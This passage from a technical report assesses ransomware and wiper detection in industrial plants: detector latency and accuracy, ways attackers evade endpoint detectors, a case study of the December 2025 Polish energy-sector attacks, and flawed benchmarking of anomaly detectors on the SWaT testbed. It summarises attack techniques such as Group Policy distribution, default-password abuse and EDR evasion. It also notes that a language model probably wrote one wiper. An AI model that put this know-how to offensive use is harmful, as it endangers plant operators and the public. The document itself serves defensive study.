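| Average of ten family medians (Davis) | 38 | 4 | 115 | 2,300 |
| LockBit, median (Davis) | 282 | 28 | 845 | 16,900 |
| LockBit, fastest sample (Davis) | 396 | 40 | 1,190 | 23,700 |
| LockBit 3.0 (Paganini) | 524 | 52 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| Rorschach (Paganini) | 815 | 81 | 2,440 | 48,900 |

CanCal's advertised maximum loss of 1.21% of files is three seconds divided by the 4 minutes 9 seconds that Splunk's fastest sample took to encrypt its files, not a count of lost files.

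The last column shows that a person is too slow to stop encryption on the first computer. In the minute an analyst might take to read an alert, a typical LockBit sample encrypts about 17% of Splunk's files, and in five minutes it encrypts 86%. Davis hypothesized at the outset that it is too late to respond effectively once ransomware is running, and he advises defenders to concentrate on the days before. He is clearly right about human responders, but CanCal's results suggest that software can still save most of the files if it acts automatically.

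That is an argument for terminating a process, which does limited harm if the detector is wrong. Isolating a computer can do more, particularly if it runs the dairy's only operator screen. Once the software has stopped the encryption, an analyst has time to decide whether to isolate the machine.

Average speeds also don't show which files are encrypted first. In ten-minute runs for *SAFARI* (2025), a framework for testing ransomware on isolated machines, LockBit encrypted only about 30% of the files and WannaCry 12%. But LockBit concentrated on the Desktop folder, where people keep what they are working on. In a plant, the number of files encrypted can be an even worse guide to the damage. Losing 800 old reports would matter less to the dairy than losing the historian's database. A virtual machine's disk is usually one or a few very large files, and encrypting the beginning of one may be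 enough to stop the machine.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has cut the delay further. The detector in *Towards Low-Latency and Adaptive Ransomware Detection Using Contrastive Learning* (2025) raised the alarm in under 100 milliseconds on average, because its training penalised late verdicts as well as wrong ones. Without that penalty, it typically took 400 to 500 milliseconds. These delay figures cover only six ransomware variants. *ranDecepter* (2025) covers 1,134 samples from 30 families. It caught 204 of them before they did any damage, as they created files with known ransomware extensions. This check needs only a list of extensions, not machine learning. The samples that it caught only through entropy encrypted an average of seven files before it detected them.

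A hundred milliseconds is probably fast enough, so the more interesting advances concern attacks that older detectors miss. Ahmed, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *DEFEAT* that about 44% of 67 ransomware families spread the encryption of one file across several files. They may read the original, write the result to a new file, and let a Windows system process do some of the reading, so each file's record looks harmless. DEFEAT joins the related records, turns each group into a graph, and clusters similar graphs for an analyst to label. It reached 99.2% accuracy and recognised malicious behaviour in 49 samples from 24 families that were new to it. In principle, it can detect ransomware after the first file is encrypted.

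Another approach is to monitor the processor itself. *Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive Machine Learning* (Aboelmagd, Ahasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first examines a program's code and, if it looks suspicious, monitors the program in half-second windows as it runs. The system usually uses hardware counters, which keep running totals of events such as failed memory lookups with little overhead. When the estimated risk jumps or the model's prediction is uncertain, it switches on processor tracing, which records one program's execution in detail but uses much more memory.

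CanCal's headline delay of 2.8 seconds matches the result for tracing that is always on. The adaptive version averaged 4.15 seconds in the same comparison, long enough for LockBit to encrypt nearly 400 more files at its median speed. Accuracy was 91.9% on a test set of 385 ransomware samples and only 133 harmless programs. The published averages don't fit together perfectly, but they imply that the detector wrongly flagged between 7% and 21% of the harmless programs, which is too many for any plant to let it act alone. The representative ransomware families also include old ones such as WannaCry, Locky and Petya, and some of the samples only lock the screen or display fake virus warnings.

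Two projects cover Linux, which many servers run. Begovic, Al-Ali and Malluhi (2025), in *Exploiting ftrace's function_graph Tracer Features for Machine Learning*, recorded which functions the core of the operating system called and detected encryption with 99.28% accuracy. Their examples were scripted encryption jobs rather than ransomware, so the result shows that a model can recognise encryption, but not that it can tell ransomware from a backup program that encrypts files. *Building a Robust Risk-Based Access Control System* (2026) reports success against real Linux ransomware that was absent from the training data, but only for a few families. When ransomware flooded the disk with small writes, that system's handwritten rules generally reacted before its learned model.

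*Rhea* (2026) moves detection from the attacked machine to the cloud that hosts it, and checks whether files still follow their format. Encrypting a photograph may not make its data more random, but it does break the format. *Rhea* made no errors on 78 live samples.

High accuracy is normal in this field, and the gaps in the test data are a better guide to how a detector would perform in a plant. Daengsi and colleagues list the lack of strong, diverse datasets among the main challenges. None of these results is based on a collection of industrial software, such as a historian compressing last month's readings or an engineering tool rewriting a folder of controller programs. A model trained on office applications might mistake either for ransomware. Most of the tests also run a malicious program automatically on a machine where the detector is working properly. In a real intrusion, an attacker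 with administrator rights has often had days to tamper with the detector first.

### Attacks that leave the detector nothing to stop

The most direct way to evade a detector is to switch it off. Ahmed and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the kernel, the core of the operating system, and call this the standard assumption for detectors that run on the computer. But the flawed drivers that intruders load to disable EDR run inside the kernel, so the assumption fails in the attacks that matter most to industrial companies. If a detector suddenly stops reporting, that should itself count as an alarm.

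A more lasting answer is to move the detector somewhere the attacker cannot reach. *Rhea* is one attempt. Another is to build detection into the storage drive, and *Device-Level Optimization Techniques for Solid-State Drives* (2025) surveys prototypes that do this. A drive can detect the pattern of reading and overwriting, compare the entropy of old and new data, and keep the old data for recovery. An intruder with full control of Windows would still have to defeat the drive. However, a drive handles blocks of data and has little information about which program is writing them or why, so some designs share the work with the hypervisor.

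Attackers can also encrypt files over the network, as WantToCry did, from any unprotected machine that can reach them. In that case, the only process that touches the files on the file server is the server's own file-sharing service. Terminating that service would stop the encryption but also cut off everyone who uses the server. Decoys in the shared folders would still raise an alert, but the useful response is to block the machine sending the commands, so the detector must be able to identify that machine.

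Finally, the attacker may steal data without encrypting anything. Dragos cites the group World Leaks as a leading example. Another group, Stormous, went from one claimed industrial victim in the first quarter of 2026 to 15 in the second. The Silent Ransom Group has sent people posing as IT technicians into offices, where they plug in USB drives and copy files. Copying leaves the originals intact, so entropy doesn't rise, no decoy changes, and CanCal has nothing to detect. Dragos advises defenders to look for unusual use of remote access tools, unexpected screen-sharing sessions and forbidden USB drives.

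Data theft doesn't stop a plant, but it can lead to further attacks. Leaked records of a group called The Gentlemen show that it used data stolen from one victim to break into related organisations, so drawings and passwords stolen from a supplier may help someone attack the dairy later. A lack of alerts from an encryption detector is also poor evidence that a network is clean, because the detector isn't triggered by an intruder who is still exploring the network or copying files.

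### Which machines in a plant can run one

Where the maker permits it, a detector like CanCal can run on Windows operator screens, engineering workstations and site servers, and its processing load need not be an obstacle. Deciding what the detector may do when it finds something is harder. Plant owners will want to exempt the SCADA software so that a false alarm cannot terminate it. Wang and colleagues describe companies doing the same with critical business programs, and warn that about 39% of ransomware variants use process injection to hide inside exempted programs. An owner could let the detector raise alerts about the SCADA software without acting on it, so that operators can still see the plant process, but the response to an attack would be slower.

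Wang and colleagues point out that stopping the encryption doesn't remove an attacker who still has remote control of the computer and can start the ransomware again. Isolating the computer cuts off the attacker, but they suggest that shutting down the remote access services and requiring a second login factor would disrupt users less. That suits an operator screen, which needs its connection to the controllers far more than it needs remote logins. The choice matters a great deal for the products that now isolate machines automatically.

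Controllers cannot host such software, but they also hold few files of the kind that ransomware looks for.

Many hypervisors cannot host it either, which is a more serious gap. Installing a detector inside each virtual machine doesn't help, because the ransomware runs on the hypervisor and encrypts the files that hold the machines' disks. No suspicious process or burst of renamed documents appears inside a virtual machine before it stops. Dragos notes that The Gentlemen's ransomware has versions for ESXi, a widely used hypervisor, as well as for Windows, Linux and network storage. For the dairy, protecting the hypervisor depends on restricting who can log in to it, monitoring those logins from another system, and keeping backups that nobody logged in to it can delete.

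## Poland, December 2025: an attack blocked at one plant and not at others

Attackers released wiper malware, not ransomware, at Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025. EDR software blocked it automatically at a large heat and power plant. Nothing stopped the same campaign at about 30 wind and solar farms or at a smaller heat and power plant, where the attackers mostly targeted devices that cannot run EDR software.

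CERT Polska, Poland's national team for responding to computer security incidents, investigated all of these sites. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026, covers the large plant and the farms. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August, covers the smaller plant, which took more than three months to investigate.

### A wiper that spread like ransomware

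The wiper, which investigators named DynoWiper, overwrites parts of the files on a computer's drives, skipping a short list of system folders, and then deletes files. The attack is still good evidence about ransomware because of how the wiper reached the large plant's machines. The attackers used Group Policy, which Windows administrators use to send settings and tasks to every computer in an organisation. Their script added a scheduled task to a copy of the default policy, and each computer that received the policy ran the wiper from a shared folder.

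Ransomware groups do the same. Microsoft (2026) describes an intruder at a large educational institution who used Group Policy to create a scheduled task that copied ransomware onto each device and ran it. Microsoft's *New Prestige ransomware impacts organizations in Ukraine and Poland* (2022) describes an earlier attack that used the default policy itself. ESET, whose security product was running at the large plant, reports in *DynoWiper update* that attackers in Ukraine had used a single script to distribute both wipers and ransomware. In all these cases, security software on a workstation has to deal with an unfamiliar program that arrives by a trusted route and starts rewriting files on many machines at once.

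The Polish attack differed from ransomware attacks in other ways. DynoWiper has no features for hiding from antivirus software, and CERT Polska describes no attempt to switch off the plant's EDR, which ransomware groups routinely try to do. In the case Microsoft describes, the intruder created a policy to disable the security software about ten minutes before trying to send out the ransomware. The Polish wiper was therefore probably easier to block than a careful ransomware attack would be. The attackers also ruined controllers at the other Polish sites, which ransomware groups have little reason to do.

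On the same day, the attackers hit a manufacturer with a different wiper, also sent out through Group Policy. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote most of it. The wiper overwrote about two-thirds of each file in short pieces, which was slower than overwriting the whole file. IOActive (2026), a security consultancy, concludes that using AI seems to have made the wiper worse. CERT Polska doesn't report what protected the manufacturer or how much it lost, so the case adds little to the comparison.

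CERT Polska linked the attackers' infrastructure to a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra. ESET attributed the wiper with medium confidence to the Russia-aligned group Sandworm. In *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, the UK government joined EU states in attributing the attack to Centre 16 of Russia's FSB.

### Early alerts at the large plant

The large plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska dates the first traces of an intruder there to between March and May 2025. The intruder reached a gateway machine through the plant's FortiGate, a combined firewall and VPN device. They then moved on to a domain controller, a server that checks logins for the whole organisation. From there they took screenshots, listed running programs and opened files on other machines, most of which had "scada" in their names. They worked mainly during office hours.

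Nearly a month after reaching the domain controller, the intruder unpacked an archive on it. The EDR software immediately detected a likely attempt to steal credentials, because someone was copying the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins and holds password data. This was at least five months before the wiper attack. CERT Polska describes no response by the plant, and in the second half of July the intruder copied the entire database of accounts. After that, reliably removing the intruder would have required changing every password in the organisation.

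In late 2025, an intruder again logged in through VPN accounts that did not require a second factor. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that this was the same intruder as before, although the continued interest in industrial systems suggests it was. The EDR software detected traces of Impacket, a set of tools for running commands on other computers, and antivirus software quarantined another copy of LSASS's memory. ESET dates an attempt to copy that memory to early December. The intruder still copied the account database again, stole the configurations of several firewalls and added a firewall rule that allowed all traffic to one device without logging it.

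The plant's security software had therefore detected the intruder at least three times in the months before the attack, but the alerts made no visible difference and the intruder kept going. An early alert only helps if someone has the time and authority to investigate it. These alerts may also look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. CERT Polska doesn't report how many other alerts the staff had to read in those months, and much of what the intruder did, such as logging in by remote desktop, was also what employees did every day.

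Letting the software act on the first alert would have been harder to justify than letting it block the wiper, because the first detection was probably on the domain controller, and isolating that machine could have disrupted logins across the company.

### How the block worked

On the morning of 29 December, the attacker logged in through the VPN, moved to a domain controller and launched the wiper through Group Policy. The antivirus software did not recognise the file, and the wiper started running on more than 100 machines. The EDR software used canary files, which are decoys like CanCal's, to stop the overwriting on those machines. CERT Polska does not say how many files were lost before then.

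Neither CERT Polska nor ESET indicates that this detection used machine learning. A handwritten rule is enough to raise an alarm when a decoy changes. The case is therefore evidence for automatic blocking but not for machine learning, although the product may well contain learned models too.

Decoys also suited this wiper particularly well, because a decoy alarm doesn't depend on how much of a file changes. DynoWiper writes 16 bytes at a time at no more than 4,096 places in a file, so it changes at most 64 kilobytes before moving on to deletion. In a one-gigabyte database, that is less than a hundredth of one percent, far too little to noticeably change the file's overall entropy.

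After the block, the attacker still had administrator rights over the whole network. The files' timestamps, which are easy to forge, indicate that the attacker compiled a second version of the wiper at 13:17 UTC that day and a third at 14:10. ESET, which has an interest in the result, says its product "appears to have interfered with the execution of all three variants". CERT Polska agrees that the later attempt failed. If the attacker had used those hours to disable the EDR software instead of adjusting the wiper, the attack might have succeeded.

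The attacker found one way around the EDR software. They used a server's remote console to start the machine from a small Linux system, then overwrote parts of its disks with random data. Security software installed in Windows doesn't run when the machine starts from another operating system. CERT Polska found traces of permanent destruction on disks attached to one server, and of attempts to reconfigure a disk array.

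The plant's customers kept their heating. It is less clear whether they would have lost it without the block, because ESET found nothing in the wiper aimed at industrial devices, and a plant may keep running for a while without its office computers. But with more than 100 ruined machines and an intruder who had spent months looking at SCADA systems, the managers would have faced, in freezing weather, much the same decision as Colonial's supervisor. The UK government's claim that 500,000 people could have lost *electricity* goes further than CERT Polska's reports support.

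### Wind and solar farms: default passwords

Each farm feeds the grid through a substation that usually has no staff on site. Every substation had a FortiGate device that accepted VPN logins from the internet without a second factor. Operators in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen login may have given the attackers access to several substations.

The attackers' main targets were remote terminal units (RTUs), the controllers that report a substation's condition to the grid operator and carry out the operator's commands. Most of the farms used Hitachi models that still had their factory login. Its account, named "Default", had permission to replace the firmware, the software built into the device. The attackers uploaded firmware with 240 bytes of invalid code at the program's starting point, so each controller kept crashing and restarting. Some of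 the controllers could check the digital signature on new firmware, but nobody had turned the check on, and it had a flaw that could have let the attackers bypass it.

At farms with controllers from another maker, Mikronika, the attackers logged in with the default password and ran a command to delete every file. They also reset the devices that connect serial equipment to the network, changed their passwords and assigned them unreachable addresses, which slowed repairs.

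The grid operators could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CISA calls this a loss of view and control in an alert quoted by CyberScoop. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation as well, although losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

Endpoint software could not have protected the RTUs. They cannot run it, and the attackers logged in and used the devices' built-in maintenance functions. EDR software on a nearby Windows computer would not have helped either, because it doesn't monitor what happens inside a controller.

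Some substations also had a Windows 10 operator screen, which could in principle have run EDR. On 8 December, the attackers used a default administrator password to log in to some of these screens and added a firewall rule, named "Microsoft Update", that allowed file sharing. On 29 December, they used this access to run DynoWiper. Where the password was different, the attackers tried to break it and failed, and the screen was not wiped.

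Logs that Mikronika later recovered from its controllers contain network scans and login attempts on 25 December at every farm that used them. A network monitor could have raised an alert about this activity, leaving four days to act, but somebody would have had to deal with an alert from an unstaffed substation on Christmas Day.

### The smaller plant and the private cellular network

The second heat and power plant supplies about 50,000 residents. The attackers reached it from a wind farm they had already broken into. The farm's substation had a cellular router with a SIM card for a private network (a private APN) that the grid operator uses to communicate with equipment at many sites. The farm met the grid operator's requirements for how data should travel to the RTU, but nobody had set requirements for the router's administration page, which the attackers could reach through the compromised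 firewall. They logged in and tunnelled through the router into the private network. CERT Polska could not establish how they got the password.

That network allowed any device to connect to any other. The attackers began scanning it on 18 December and found a WAGO controller at the heat and power plant that still had its default administrator password. The plant used the controller to communicate with the grid operator, but the controller was also connected to the plant's own OT network, which gave the attackers a way in. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used such a route. The Hacker News points out that neither the wind farm nor the plant ran the network that connected them.

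The attackers spent a week exploring the plant. They tried several times to log in to its firewall but failed. On Sunday 21 December they scanned the internal network. In one segment, they scanned the SCADA system's address first. On 25 December they connected to three Siemens PLCs.

The attackers returned at about 5:30 a.m. on 29 December. According to the plant's staff, they switched the PLCs to STOP and set a password that prevented anyone from restarting them. At about 7:00 a.m. the steam turbine stopped, along with the system that treats water for use in the plant. The attackers also disabled seven serial device servers and three network switches, so quickly that CERT Polska is confident they had automated this part.

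Staff started the recovery at about 7:30, resetting the PLCs to factory settings and reloading the control programs from backups. The outage was short enough that customers lost neither heat nor electricity. But the attackers remained in the network until about 10:10, so for more than two and a half hours they could presumably have stopped the controllers again.

The staff did not yet know there had been an attack. Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant, and the company assumed one of their engineers had made a mistake. It reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska already knew about the other attacks, so it treated the stoppage as a possible attack. By then the factory resets had erased the PLCs' logs, and the attackers had wrecked the WAGO controller as they left.

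The operators saved this plant by acting quickly and using good backups, without help from a detector. A detector could still have alerted the staff to an intruder, giving them a reason to cut the connection before restoring anything. It would have had to monitor the network. The Hacker News reports that the attackers needed no malware and that every destructive step used a function the devices support, so EDR software on every Windows machine in the plant might have found nothing to block.

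A network detector would have had a good chance of catching the intrusion, because a controller installed to exchange data with the grid operator would not normally scan the plant's network. CERT Polska reconstructed part of the intrusion from network traffic logs, so some of the evidence already existed eight days before the turbine stopped. It now advises companies to trust a private cellular network no more than the internet if they can't check its security, and to watch for unexpected traffic.

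### How fair the comparison is

The outcomes line up fairly well with whether EDR software could run on the equipment the attackers chose.

| Target | Could EDR software protect it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workstations at the large plant | Yes, and it was running | Overwriting halted on more than 100 machines |
| Server disks at the large plant | Not after the server started from another system | Data destroyed on disks attached to at least one server |
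| Windows operator screens at the farms | In principle | Data destroyed on screens with the default password |
| RTUs at the farms | No | Remote monitoring and control lost |
| PLCs at the smaller plant | No | Turbine and water treatment stopped |

The farms' operator screens are the closest match for the large plant's workstations, because the attackers ran the same program on both, in copies that differed only in a leftover file path. The program destroyed data on the screens, whereas the EDR software halted it at the plant. But CERT Polska doesn't say whether the screens had any EDR software, so this isn't quite a comparison of machines with and without it.

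The sites also differed in more than their detectors. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, written while the company was helping with the response, notes that small renewable sites have tight budgets, depend on remote access and are often too small for security regulations to apply. They also tend to share standard configurations, so an attack that works at one site can work at many. A plant that heats enough homes for a large city probably has more security staff and better backups. The difference in outcome between that plant and an unstaffed substation therefore can't be attributed entirely to the EDR software.

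This objection is much weaker within the large plant, where the budget, the staff and the attacker were the same. On a single day, the software protected workstations running it, while the attacker destroyed data on a server by starting it without Windows. The comparison is small, but the difference is hard to explain by how well the company was run. It supports the view that coverage decided the outcome, and that automatic blocking can prevent serious damage at a plant operator even after people have missed or ignored months of alerts.

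CERT Polska doesn't report whether the same decoys had ever caused a false alarm by stopping a harmless program at the plant. An owner would need to know this to decide whether to allow automatic blocking on an operator screen.

Better passwords would probably have protected the farms more than any detector. The attack on the substations was at least partly automated and went through the devices in order of network address. When it failed at one address, it did not continue to the later ones in that part of the network, so a single device with a changed password might have protected all the devices after it.

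## The SWaT water testbed: detecting anomalies in the physical process

The attackers in Poland did much of their damage to controllers, which cannot run EDR software. An owner can still check on a controller by monitoring the equipment it operates. If an inlet valve opens and the tank doesn't fill, something is wrong, no matter which computer the attacker used to get in. Wolsing (2026) counted at least 1,109 people who published ideas for detecting intrusions in industrial systems between 2019 and 2021, in *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*. Many of the detectors that monitor the physical process are tested on SWaT, a small water-treatment plant in Singapore.

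### Six stages and eleven days

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a scaled-down but working plant that treats about five gallons of water a minute. Its six stages, each with its own PLC, are water intake, chemical testing and dosing, filtration, dechlorination, inorganic purification and disposal. A SCADA system records all 51 sensors and actuators (valves, pumps and other devices that act on the water) once a second.

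iTrust, the research centre that runs the plant, recorded the best-known dataset in December 2015. The plant ran normally for seven days, and researchers attacked it over the next four. They placed themselves between the controllers and the SCADA system and altered readings or commands. Wolsing counts 36 attacks, while Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, count 41, five of which had no physical effect.

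Three attacks on the intake tank, all from the first morning, show the range of methods. The researchers forced the inlet valve open for more than 15 minutes, and the water rose past its normal maximum of about 800 mm. Next they switched on a backup pump, and the flow out of the tank rose sharply. Then they forged the level reading, raising it by 1 mm every second. A controller that receives such readings can keep pumping when the tank is nearly empty, which damages the pump.

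Wolsing describes four other datasets that researchers often use.

| Dataset | Process | Values recorded | Normal data for training | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Water treatment | 51 | 7 days | 36 |
| WADI | Water distribution | 127 | 14 days | 14 |
| BATADAL | Simulated city water network | 43 | About a year, hourly | 14 |
| HAI | Boiler, turbine and pumped water storage | 79 | 2.5 days in Wolsing's tests | 50 |
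| Gas pipeline | Miniature pipeline | Network packets | No separate period | 35 types, repeated |

None of these attacks is ransomware. The SWaT attackers ran each attack only once, so nobody can measure how reliably a detector catches the same attack on a different day. Wolsing calls WADI and BATADAL nearly useless for judging how well a detector handles a particular kind of attack, because they contain so few attacks and repeat none.

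### From a prediction error to an alarm

Engineers can specify how a plant should behave based on its physics and design, but this takes a long time. Raman, Ahmed and Mathur note in *Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems* that detectors that learn from data are easier and faster to build. Most of these detectors start with a model trained only on normal operation.

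Some models predict the next readings from the last few. Others, such as autoencoders, reconstruct the current readings. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses the 51 values into a smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds them. Because it is trained only on normal combinations of values, it should rebuild abnormal ones badly.

The detector then calculates the error, or difference, between the model's output and the real readings, and usually combines the errors from all the sensors into one score. Koistinen and colleagues average squared errors over all 51 values, with a different error measure for on/off states. The drawback of averaging is that a large error in one sensor is divided by 51.

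A detector could raise an alarm whenever the score is high, but sensors are noisy and a single bad reading means little. Many detectors therefore accumulate the errors. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Based on Cross-Domain Representation Learning*, describe the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, as a way to pick up slight but significant shifts. Its formula is

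S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + error(t) − drift).

Here "drift" is a fixed allowance for ordinary error. If the error is smaller than the allowance, the sum falls, though never below zero. If the error stays larger, the sum grows until it crosses the alert threshold.

Suppose the intake tank's valve is shut and its pumps are off, so the model predicts a steady level of 700 mm. The allowance is 2 mm and the alert threshold is 8.

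| Reading | Measured level (mm) | Error (mm) | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 701 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 699 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 704 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 705 | 5 | 2 + 5 − 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 706 | 6 | 5 + 6 − 2 | 9 |

The fifth reading triggers the alarm, although no error exceeds 6 mm. A single error of 7 mm would raise the sum to 5, and a few ordinary readings would then bring it back to zero.

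The allowance is also a weak point. Many models predict each reading from the ones just before it, so gradually falsified readings shift the predictions too. In the SWaT attack that raised the level reading by 1 mm a second, such a model might be wrong by only 1 mm each time. With an allowance of 2 mm, the sum would stay at zero. An allowance of 0.5 mm would trigger the alarm after 17 seconds, but it would also cause more false alarms from ordinary noise.

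Koistinen and colleagues use nearly the opposite rule. Their preferred score counts only increases in the error from one ten-second window to the next, so it reacts to sudden changes and largely ignores slow ones. It missed the 1 mm forgery and the attack that forced the inlet valve open. Wolsing describes a much simpler detector that could have caught the valve attack. It searches normal data for rules that always hold, such as "if the inlet valve is open, the level is below the maximum".

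### High scores for poor detectors

Researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines precision with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 score is usually calculated moment by moment, so an attack that lasts an hour counts for sixty times as much as one that lasts a minute. SWaT has one very long attack, on a pump, which disturbs the whole plant and is easy to detect. Koistinen and colleagues estimate that it accounts for about 60% of all the attack data (elsewhere they say more than 40%). A detector that found only this attack and raised no false alarms would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 score of 0.75, which is higher than the scores of several neural networks they tested.

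| Detector (Koistinen and colleagues) | F1 | False positive rate | Attacks detected, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.24 | 86% | 33 |
| Autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.3% | 5 |
| Graph model, threshold chosen for the best F1 | 0.77 | 0.4% | 15 |
| Same graph model, threshold set on normal data | 0.03 | 0.1% | 20 |

The detector in the last row has by far the worst F1 score, but most plant owners would prefer it to the others. Its alarm comes on when an attack begins to disturb the plant and is mostly off after that, which lowers its score because F1 counts the rest of the attack as missed. The number of attacks detected can also mislead on its own. The support vector machine detected 33, but it also flagged 86% of normal operation.

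Some researchers try to correct for long attacks with point adjustment, which credits a detector with catching every moment of an attack if it flags any one of them. This can make a useless detector look excellent. A detector that flags 1% of all seconds at random has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰) of hitting a ten-minute attack at least once, so it gets credit for nearly every attack. Attacks make up about 12% of the SWaT test data, so the random detector's adjusted precision is about 93% and its F1 score is about 0.96. Without the adjustment, its F1 score is below 0.02.

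The adjustment makes some sense because, as Wolsing argues, it may be enough for SWaT to detect an attack at any point while it is going on, since an operator needs only one alarm to start investigating. But it counts attacks as whole events and false alarms second by second, and counting both as events would be fairer. Wolsing illustrates the problem with two imaginary detectors that each catch one of two attacks and raise one false alarm. Their F1 scores differ, at 31% and 50%, mainly because one keeps its alarm on for longer.

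Event counting still leaves the problem of imprecise labels. After the attack on the inlet valve ended, the tank took a while to drain to its normal level. An alarm that stayed on during that time was arguably correct, but it counts as a false positive under the labels. Koistinen and colleagues found that 40% of their graph model's false positives on the physical data were closely connected to an attack.

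Results can also look too good because of how the threshold was chosen. Researchers often try many thresholds on the labelled test data and report the one with the best F1 score, as in the second and third rows of the table. A plant cannot do this because it has no labelled record of the attacks it will face. For the last row, Koistinen and colleagues set aside a period of normal operation and chose a threshold that only one in a thousand of its scores exceeded. A plant owner could do the same, and this method also detected more attacks.

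Chance explains little of that result, since a detector raising alarms at random at the same rate would place only about five in all the attack periods combined. However, one alarm in a thousand ten-second windows still means a false alarm roughly every three hours. Koistinen and colleagues cite a view that even one false alarm in six months can be too many for industry. Meeting that standard would require a rate about a thousand times lower, which they could not reach with six days of baseline data.

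### Attacks left out of training

A classifier trained on labelled attacks can score highly just by recognising them again. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues tested this on the gas pipeline dataset in *A False Sense of Security?* (2022). The dataset contains 274,628 network packets, about 22% of them from attacks, which fall into seven categories. The researchers removed one category at a time from the training data of three published detectors, then measured how well each detected attacks from that category.

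A random forest, which combines many decision trees, caught 97.8% of the packets that carried malicious changes to the controller's settings when its training data included such attacks, but only 2.2% when it didn't. A neural network's recall on commands that wrongly changed the state of equipment fell from 90.3% to 6.3% when those attacks were left out of its training. Precision, the share of alarms that were correct, barely changed in either case, so a researcher who checked only precision would have missed the problem.

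The random forest and the neural network still caught almost all the attacks that misused the protocol's function codes, even without having trained on any. Whether a detector catches an unfamiliar attack probably depends on how strange the packets look. Some attacks that forged pressure readings sent values of 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, which stand out under almost any model. Another type sent plausible values such as 7.52, as an attacker who wants to stay hidden would, and all three detectors did much worse on it when they had not trained on any examples.

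These results are from 2022 and cover three detectors on one small dataset. They apply most directly to classifiers. Most SWaT detectors learn only from normal data, so they have no attack examples to memorise, but Kus and colleagues note that these detectors generally catch fewer attacks and raise more false alarms. Some of the near-perfect results in this field therefore come from training detectors on the same attacks used to test them.

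A single "attack" label also hides how much attacks differ. *Between Zeros and Ones* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis et al., 2026) measures five patterns, such as sudden spikes, steady trends and rapid reversals, in one-minute stretches of data from SWaT, WADI and HAI. In HAI, readings jump more during attacks than in normal operation, but in SWaT they jump less. SWaT's typical spike score is 0.216 in normal operation and 0.032 during attacks, apparently because many readings freeze. A detector that does well on SWaT may mainly have learned to flag unusually still data.

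Kampourakis and colleagues also trained a random forest to separate attacks from normal operation, and it reached an F1 score of 85% on SWaT. The score fell to 38% when the model also had to identify the pattern. They caution against overinterpreting the drop, since the second task is harder and they devised the pattern labels themselves. The pattern still matters to an operator, because a valve that slams shut may call for an immediate stop, while a sensor whose readings drift slowly may only need recalibration over the next few hours.

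### Graph models and language models

An alarm from an ordinary process detector doesn't identify which sensor or actuator someone has manipulated. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, describe this as a weakness of the whole approach. The sensor with the largest error may not be the one under attack, because water carries a disturbance from one stage to the next.

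One response is to use graph models, which treat each sensor and actuator as a point in a network and learn which ones influence which. When Koistinen and colleagues' model raises an alarm, it lists the three devices with the largest errors and the strongest links between them. It detected 20 attacks in the physical data, and in 15 cases the list included a device that the attack had affected. In one of those 15 cases, the researchers had forged a pressure reading at the filters. The alarm came about 14 minutes after the attack began, and the list included the pressure sensor and a flow meter several stages away. Another attack, on a tank level, took 38 minutes to detect.

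A slow alarm can still be useful because people often have time to respond to a problem in a physical process. Wolsing points out that a tank takes a while to overflow. But 14 minutes could be far too long for a boiler, and SWaT results are a poor guide to equipment that can fail in seconds.

Graph models can also combine sensor readings with network traffic. Zhan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who forges water-level readings that look normal. A model of the physical data may miss the attack, but the forged messages leave unusual patterns in the traffic. Koistinen and colleagues found some support for combining the two. Their model detected 20 attacks from the physical data and 22 from network traffic that included message contents. Together, the two versions found 26. Without message contents, the traffic model was useless. Even when its alarms happened to come at the right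 time, they were on the wrong controllers.

Large language models have not yet removed the need to tune a detector for each plant. *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (Lenz, Raab and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploratory test of one on SWaT with no hand-set parameters. Monitoring the whole plant needed more than the 96 GB of graphics memory available. Given one stage at a time, the model raised alarms almost constantly, except on stage five, where the readings vary little. Better models and hardware may fix these problems, but operators would still need to know why an alarm went off, and Lenz and colleagues could not extract an explanation from the model.

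Much simpler methods may be good enough. In *Comparison of industrial control system anomaly detection methods*, Sobonski and Roedig (2024) simulated an autoclave, a pressurised oven used in manufacturing. They found that simple detectors did very well without large numbers of attack examples, but performed less well when the surrounding conditions changed.

### When normal changes

A process detector compares a plant's current readings with a baseline from its training data, but changes other than attacks also move the readings away from that baseline. The dairy might start making cream, which heats differently from milk. The milk may arrive warmer in summer. Deposits build up in the pasteuriser, so the steam valve has to open a little wider each week to hold 72 °C.

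SWaT is a useful test of this because researchers recorded data from it again in later years. When Koistinen and colleagues ran their 2015 model on normal data from 2017, the false positive rate rose about tenfold, to three or four alarms an hour. Most of these alarms came from the same few sensors, including one that measures water quality. The plant was a research facility that made the same product throughout, so a busy factory could well have more false alarms.

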